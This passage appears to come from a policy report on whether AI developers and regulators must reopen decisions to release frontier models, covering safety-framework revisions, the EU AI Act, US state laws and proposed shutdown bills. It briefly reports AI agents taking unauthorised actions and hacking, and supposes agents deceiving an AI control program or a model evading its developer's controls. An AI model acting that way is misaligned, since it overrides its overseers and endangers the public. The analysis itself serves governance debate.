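Anthropic's fixed interval filled that gap, because testers returning after three months could try tools and prompts invented since. But the interval was hard to keep. In its account of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admits it finished one round of tests three days late. Some of its tests also lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model try several times and keeping the best answer. The company concluded that the three-month rule had made its teams put frequency ahead of quality. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months of accumulated improvements.

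This resembles the worry that deadlines made the FDA's drug reviews worse, though Anthropic offers only its own experience as evidence. The old rule also had the advantage of being precise enough to show that the company was three days late, as it admitted.

Version 3.0 replaced both triggers with Risk Reports in February 2026. A broad report can reveal gradual changes that no single test would, such as a safeguard weakening while attackers improve. But each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication and may omit later events, so about seven months could pass before a report has to cover a discovery made just after that date.

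The policy does not require Anthropic to repeat its tests on older models for each report, and it lets the company analyse similar models together. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the analysis of misaligned behaviour takes up more than 60 pages, but models other than Mythos 5 and one called Model 2 get about a page. This brief coverage is reasonable if weaker models can do nothing dangerous that the strongest ones cannot, but weaker models may have weaker safeguards or more users.

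### The lost promise to withdraw

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained something close to a duty to reopen deployment decisions. If a released model turned out to have dangerous abilities that the tests had missed, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and examine existing uses for serious risks.

The versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from October 2024 to February 2026 were stricter in one respect. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, the policy committed the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and substitute a less capable one until the safeguards were ready.

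An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required it to withdraw a model in some circumstances, but version 3.4 only allows it to. Version 3.4 does commit Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, one that can dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" but could decide not to.

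Anthropic's reason is that one company's caution may not make the world safer. If Anthropic stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose influence over safety. This argument is stronger for training a new model than for withdrawing an old one, because a company that suspends one faulty model can keep its researchers and sell its other models. Withdrawal would still achieve little if users could get the same dangerous help from a competitor the next day.

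### How specific are the promises?

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard cannot fully explain the low scores.

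Under the standard used to score companies' policies, a developer should keep checking that its safeguards work for as long as a model is in use. Continuous monitoring counts towards the score for "risk treatment", on which the median company got 21%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that re-tests often, but only for risks already on its list, could still miss a fault like the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had no test for.

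Stelling and colleagues also found that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. An outsider cannot show that a company broke a promise to consider something. But the grades assess only written policies, and a company may re-examine its models more often than it promises to. The grades also predate Anthropic's switch to Risk Reports.

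### What changes between versions

*Silent Revision*, published in September 2026, measured how these promises change. The study collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. It recorded whether each new version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed a commitment, moved it to another document, or added a new one. It counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

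| Revision | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened those commitments. The share stayed between 67% and 78% when the study left out any one developer.

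The study then compared the revisions with the companies' own accounts of them, such as changelogs or blog posts. Eight revisions had such an account, and the other four were all by xAI, which published none. A reader of the eight accounts could not have identified 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) or 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). For some of the 130 weakenings, the company mentioned the general subject but did not explain what changed or in which direction. Across changes of every kind, the accounts did not mention 30% even in general terms.

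Some of the changes affect whether a trigger can ever take effect. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at research progress accelerating substantially from the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as by doubling. The next version refers only to "historical rates", though the company's announcement said it had sharpened its thresholds. Without the number and the dates, it is harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. In its early framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Version 2 keeps only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and the company's twelve-item changelog doesn't mention that the promise was removed.

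The finding that companies mostly loosened their commitments is more reliable than the exact figure of 70%, because both the coding and the count have limits. A Claude model did the first round of coding under the author's direction, and no other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models agreed well on which changes were material, but less well on whether companies had fully announced them. The count gives every commitment equal weight. It also leaves out Anthropic's revisions that came with a redline, a copy that marks every edit. Including them would have lowered the share of undisclosed changes.

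### A promise that its maker can amend

Suppose evidence in the seventh month after a model's release shows that the model has crossed a threshold in its developer's framework. The developer can act on the model as promised, or it can raise the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both decide on deployment and propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

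In February 2026, according to Dawn (2026), Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI when rivals were close to matching it. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if others made no similar commitments. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". His reply is a better answer to the charge of deception than to the objection that any customer or regulator who relied on the old pledge has lost it.

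The argument for letting companies amend their safety policies is that they write them before they understand the risks. The third version of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean twice as much progress or twice as much output per researcher, and doubling researchers' output does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic removed the ambiguity five weeks later. It had also found that tests named in its first policy went out of date. If Anthropic had been unable to change its 2023 policy, it would have had to keep using poor tests on models that hardly anyone still uses.

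This is a good reason to change the rules for future models, but a weaker reason to change them while a case is open. A company could tighten its framework immediately but delay any loosening by 60 days, and use the old text to judge evidence that had already arrived. Anthropic's policy has no such delay. It sets roadmap goals for improving safety, and the company publicly grades its progress on them, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments.

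Better disclosure would at least let outsiders object in time. California and the European Union already require companies to explain changes to their frameworks. *Silent Revision* recommends that they also list every material change and its direction. A redline, which marks changes from the previous text, provides most of this information with little effort. When Anthropic updated its framework from version 3.0 to 3.1, the redline marked all five material changes, but the written summaries did not identify two of them. The company published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

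### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, outside evaluators began working inside the largest developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a plan to give these evaluators the same kind of access as its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

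OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what such access can achieve. METR saw a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The public could not have learned this from Anthropic's report alone.

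*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November, five days after that review, that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, fuller logs of its AI development and stronger testing of its safeguards, but not to reconsidering any model it already sells.

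None of the evaluators can force a company to reconsider a release. They can embarrass the company, and their findings may persuade its board or a regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's comparison of evaluators to bank supervisors, because banks take supervisors seriously for fear of government penalties, which METR cannot impose.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has slightly more formal power. It can require Anthropic to commission an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about the findings. The trust's approval is necessary only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks from other companies' models.

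### Pauses that leave released models alone

Both companies also paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI did so in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. One incident involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, which selected customers were already using, so the pause did not cover it.

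In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced a longer delay on 30 November. To work on security and alignment first, the company would not begin the main training run for its next model until January, at least six weeks later than planned. No incident had prompted the delay. The company could extend it if progress by January was too slow (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It was also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Models already on sale stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

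Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. After StanislavKrym (2026) posted *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the company had reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed to the staff moves as evidence that it was making real sacrifices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the announcement a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

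Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This works like a short internal review window, which would have been long enough to find the Fable 5 bypass but not to produce METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in. The wait restricts only Anthropic's own research use of a model, so it would not stop sales or require the company to reconsider a release.

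Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models. He also wants mandatory testing and embedded evaluators at every company. Critics said an earlier draft bill from Anthropic would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Until a law applies, Anthropic can shorten the 14 days or end the trial at any time.

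## What continuing duties does AI law already impose?

Developers cannot amend a statute as they can their own safety policies. The European Union's AI Act obliges authorities to act against some AI systems that prove dangerous after release, even if their makers broke no rule. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois oblige developers to publish and report information, but none requires anyone to reconsider a release.

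The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants or controlling a water supply, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies often build them into their products.

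### High-risk systems after they go on sale

A company that puts a high-risk system on the market must follow a written plan to collect and analyse evidence about the system's performance for as long as people use it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, requires the European Commission to publish guidance on these plans by 2 September 2027.

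The company must also report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that the two-day limit also covers a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Because these limits run from the day the company learns of the incident, it cannot gain time by investigating slowly, as a carmaker can under the American rules on car defects.

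After reporting, the company must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. Under general EU product law, these measures can include a withdrawal or recall if nothing less would remove a serious risk.

Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements. *Article 43* requires another assessment after a substantial modification. Under *Recital 128*, this includes a new intended purpose or a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture. A system that keeps learning after sale does not need a new assessment for changes its maker specified in the first one. The FDA similarly approves change plans for medical software. New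 evidence about an unchanged system does not trigger a reassessment under this rule.

When an outside body assesses a system, the certificate it issues expires. The Commission's text of *Article 44* sets a maximum of five years for regulated products and four for systems with a listed sensitive purpose, and any extension requires a reassessment. If the outside body finds before then that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the maker corrects the fault by a deadline. But the Digital Omnibus notes that, among the sensitive purposes on the act's list, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently require outside assessment, so a tool that screens job applicants has no certificate that could expire.

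### When a lawful system is still dangerous

Under the Commission's text of *Article 79*, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate the system. If the system does not comply with the act, the authority must require corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall.

Under the Commission's text of *Article 82*, the act also covers high-risk systems that comply with it. If an authority finds that such a system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it "shall require" the company to remove that risk. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, within whatever period the authority sets. This is a duty to reopen a deployment decision even if the company did nothing wrong.

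The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states immediately. The Commission then consults them and the company, and decides whether the measure is justified. This review makes it harder for one government to punish a company it dislikes by calling a lawful product dangerous. However, the act doesn't set a number of days for the authority's evaluation or the Commission's decision, and the authority may decide that it doesn't yet have sufficient reason to begin an evaluation.

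The Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises many systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus lets a national authority ask the office to look into a suspected infringement. Within four months, the office must state whether it intends to use its powers or give reasons for not doing so. A guaranteed answer is useful, but four months is long for models that often stay on the market for little more than a year.

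### What the July 2026 amendments postponed

The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Most requirements for high-risk systems had been due to apply six days later, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive purpose and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Legislators delayed them mainly because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

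The amendment did not postpone the chapter on monitoring, incidents and enforcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 82* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the rule on lawful but dangerous systems took effect. But the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so Article 82 probably applies to few systems until December 2027.

If a company lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the act's rules for such systems apply only once the company significantly changes the design. Suppose one company launches a tool for screening job applicants on 1 December 2027 and a rival launches a similar tool two days later. The rival must meet all the requirements, but the first company can keep selling new copies of its tool without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by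 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The exemption covers the whole act except its list of banned practices, so on its face it exempts older systems from Article 82 too. Their launch date works much like a final decision, because only a change in design can bring them under the act. Evidence that an unchanged system is dangerous would not be enough, though other EU laws, such as those on data protection, would still apply. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major safety improvements, since a redesign could make a system subject to all of the act's requirements.

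### General-purpose models

The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

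The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets out a procedure for meeting these duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include new tools, more computing time, a serious incident and better testing methods, which are also among the main sources of late evidence about AI systems. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

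If the risks are no longer acceptable, the code requires the company to bring them back to an acceptable level, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This goes further than the companies' own policies and is the closest existing rule to a duty to reopen the release of a frontier model. But the company decides whether its explanation still holds, using criteria it wrote itself. Signing the code is also voluntary, and the Digital Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

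*Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 93* then lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, both articles say only that the Commission "may" act, so it could leave a model on sale after an alarming evaluation without breaking the act.

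Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain if they think its developer has broken the rules. The Commission explained how in *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July. These companies may notice a fault early because they see how the model behaves in real products.

### How the Commission opens and closes a case

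The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for fining developers of general-purpose models. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The regulation lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the developer's employees have, including access to its weights. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' work, which makes it harder for the company to prepare its models for the next tests.

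In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The Commission could still ask a developer that had followed every rule to withdraw its model, but it could not issue this kind of emergency order. Article 82 applies even when a system complies with the rules, but it covers only high-risk systems.

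If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case later, and the regulation gives four examples of grounds for doing so:

- The measures it requested have not worked.
- The developer has broken a binding commitment.
- The decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.
- The systemic risks from the model have changed significantly.

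The fourth ground makes these decisions much less final than American clearances of foreign investments, because even an honest developer that wins its case can face a new one if outsiders later find a dangerous use for its model. However, the regulation does not oblige the Commission to reopen any case.

The Commission has five years to fine a developer for misconduct, counted from the day it happened or, if it was continuing, the day it stopped. Each step in an investigation, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten plus any time the case spends in court. If the misconduct ended in March 2027, the Commission would normally have until March 2032 to impose a fine. A request for documents in February 2032 would extend that to February 2037, and no later request could extend it beyond March 2037. These limits do not restrict the Commission's power to ask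 for a model's withdrawal.

### Three American state laws

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The table draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
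|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Safety framework | Annual review, with material changes published within 30 days | Much the same | Much the same |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year, from 2028 |
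| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Duty to reconsider a release | None | None | None |

Legislators have considered going further. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. It also found that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from the California and New York bills before they became law.

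The state laws could still affect a released model indirectly. California can penalise a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so the state could enforce a promise in that framework to withdraw a dangerous model. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Anthropic removed its clearest promise of this kind in February 2026, which left California little to enforce.

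### One attack under five sets of rules

Suppose a model called Heron went on sale in March 2027, is large enough to fall under all of these laws, and comes from a developer that signed the EU code. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, the developer learns that criminals have used unsupervised Heron agents to attack a company that runs water plants in Lyon and Chicago. The attack damaged the plants beyond repair and seriously injured 60 people. In Lyon, the agents deceived an AI control program that another company had first sold in January 2028. The program's maker learns of the attack the same morning.

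| Rules | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Heron's developer, to the AI Office | 8 March | The Commission may evaluate Heron and request its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU, high-risk systems | The control program's maker, to the French authority | 8 March | The authority must take measures within seven days of the report |
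| California | Heron's developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 21 March | A penalty if the report is late |
| New York | Heron's developer, to the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 9 March | A penalty if the report is late |
| Illinois | Heron's developer, to the designated state agency | 9 a.m. on 9 March | A penalty if the report is late, and questions at the next audit |

If the agents were still running and people were in immediate danger, California would require a warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, by 9 a.m. on 7 March. The French report might go elsewhere, because a company that has equivalent reporting duties for critical infrastructure generally reports under those rules instead.

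If the control program met all the requirements but remained easy to deceive, the French authority would have to require the maker to remove the risk, whereas the Commission could choose what to do about Heron. Heron's developer would have to update its Model Report and decide whether the risks were still acceptable. In the three states, Heron could stay on sale unchanged if its developer reported on time and followed its framework.

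Now suppose that a university team had only demonstrated the attack and nobody was hurt. None of the state laws would normally require a report, because their definitions of a critical safety incident mostly depend on actual harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape its controls. The EU code, however, would require Heron's developer to update its report if the demonstration materially undermined its case for the release.

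### Enforcement, cost and capacity

There is little enforcement to judge so far. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Sorainen's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It does not appear to have announced any fines or requested any withdrawals under those powers. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

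The EU's legislators accepted part of the objection about cost when they passed the Digital Omnibus, which describes compliance as more burdensome than expected. They simplified paperwork for smaller companies and gave everyone more time to comply. Postponing the technical requirements makes sense when standards are late, because companies would otherwise have to guess how to meet them. There is less reason to postpone incident reporting, since a company can report incidents without knowing exactly how accurate its system has to be.

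CSIS found the same core duties in all the frameworks it compared: developers must write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce the risks. Much of the work for one state should therefore count in another, which partly answers the main complaint about cost in the United States, that companies must follow a different law in each state. CSIS also found that the bills that passed mirror what companies already do, which keeps the extra cost down but also limits how much the laws change company practice.

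Companies can also struggle to tell what they must report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the threshold for a serious incident is hard to apply consistently. To help, the Commission published draft guidance with examples and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the act's deadline for the final guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

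That delay supports the other common objection, that regulators lack the people to do all this. The Digital Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive adequate resources, including enough permanent technical experts, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The office can also hire outside experts and recover the full cost of a case from a company that broke the rules. That power does not cover investigations of systems that turn out to comply, so the public would have to pay for finding dangers that the rules did not anticipate.

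## Who should be able to reopen a decision, and what should they have to show?

The EU has rules for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, but the US Congress is still choosing between proposals. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use export law to halt Fable 5. Since then, members of Congress have put forward several bills that would create a specific power to halt dangerous models, and Anthropic has circulated its own draft. The proposals differ over who would hold the power and how much the holder would have to prove.

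### Emergency orders in the July FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, including the Democrat Lori Trahan.

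The secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the danger. Before issuing it, the secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold one and decide. At the hearing, the government would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

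A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Every order would have to state the criteria for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Congress would receive a copy within three days. These requirements would have supplied much of what the government left out when it halted Fable 5.

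However, a company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, so the 18-day suspension of Fable 5 might have ended before any judge could examine it. The hearing would take place within the department, before the secretary or an officer the secretary chose. The federal district court in Washington could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge mainly asks whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

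The bill would also stop officials, including the president, from using other laws to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent another export order like June's, since officials could give a different reason, such as the risk that foreign intelligence services would obtain the model.

The secretary "may" issue an order, so the secretary has a power to reopen a release, not a duty. The bill does put duties on independent verifiers, which are licensed assessors that the largest developers would have to hire. A verifier would report at least every six months. It would also have to file an extra report within seven days of deciding that new information or newly found abilities had undermined an earlier favourable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, as the Office of Rep.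 Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) also explains. Both periods start when the verifier reaches a conclusion, so a verifier that takes longer to reach one has a later deadline, as a slow carmaker does.

Commerce would have to review every incident report from a developer, but reviewing reports from the public would be optional (it "may" review them). In the hypothetical case, the university team that discovered the model Heron's attack on water utilities could send in the evidence and never get a reply.

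### The other proposals in Congress

Three proposals from November and December would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before release, which would give the regulator an obvious point to refuse a new model, but the regulator would also need a rule for ending the approval of a model already on sale.

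The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act's emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The secretary would get this power almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. For more than a year, the secretary could therefore halt a model without the standards or embedded evaluators that would help show whether it was dangerous, much as officials could in June.

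Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company that refused would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the trigger more broadly, as a system's ability to cause "catastrophic harm". The difference matters because a model can have a dangerous ability for months without any emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the detailed rules on which incidents count.

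Lieu's bill would also require companies to have the technical means to stop a model, end users' access, and suspend risky accounts or uses, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them.

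| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Burden of proof | Length of order | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | Government must show adequate evidence at a hearing | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous model | Federal government | – | – | – |
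| MONITOR Act | Dangerous model, or release without approval | Federal government | – | – | – |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Serious and immediate danger | Commerce secretary | – | – | "Due process", without details |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Emergency such as loss of control | Department of Homeland Security | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft | Risk that Commerce sets out in a petition | Federal court | Commerce must persuade the court | – | – |

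A dash marks a point that the accounts of these proposals in Transformer and Roll Call do not cover. These details can affect how a power works in practice. For example, a company could wait out a 14-day order but not one that lasts until further notice, even if both have the same trigger.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

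### Should a judge decide?

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to halt a model. It would need to make a detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

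Suppose government scientists and a developer's scientists disagree about whether a test shows that a model can help build a weapon. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a judge would uphold the secretary's order if the government's reading of the test was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to decide which side was right.

The case for this protection comes largely from the Fable 5 order in June. A judge would have asked for evidence before customers lost access. Courts usually defer to an agency because it has studied a technical question, but the government has published no analysis of the Fable 5 flaw. A judge with a secure job also has less reason to punish a company that the administration dislikes.

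Critics think the draft would give the same protection to a company whose model really was dangerous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. The draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. Commerce's whole case would be about that danger, so a judge would still hear about it, but the instruction favours the developer.

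The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would bar the Commerce Department from setting standards for what counts as safe. Calvin concluded that getting a court order against a model would probably be harder than it is under existing law. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, said Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

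Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other objections. It is unclear from Hashim's account of the reply whether Anthropic still wants courts to decide without deference. In June the company had proposed letting the government itself block or reverse deployments that failed its tests.

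The two sides would disagree less if the law treated the first days of a suspension differently from the rest. In ordinary lawsuits, a federal judge can already grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days, and the judge can normally extend it only once unless the other side agrees. Commerce could similarly suspend a model at once and then have 14 days to persuade a judge to continue the suspension. The temporary power that the Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider, with mandatory disclosure and court review, could work this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asks for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for pausing deployment in the most serious cases. Neither group would have to accept the standard of proof in Anthropic's draft.

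### How sure should the authority be?

An authority often has to act before it knows whether a fault is real, so a law should specify how strong the authority's suspicion must be. The calculation below uses invented numbers for Heron.

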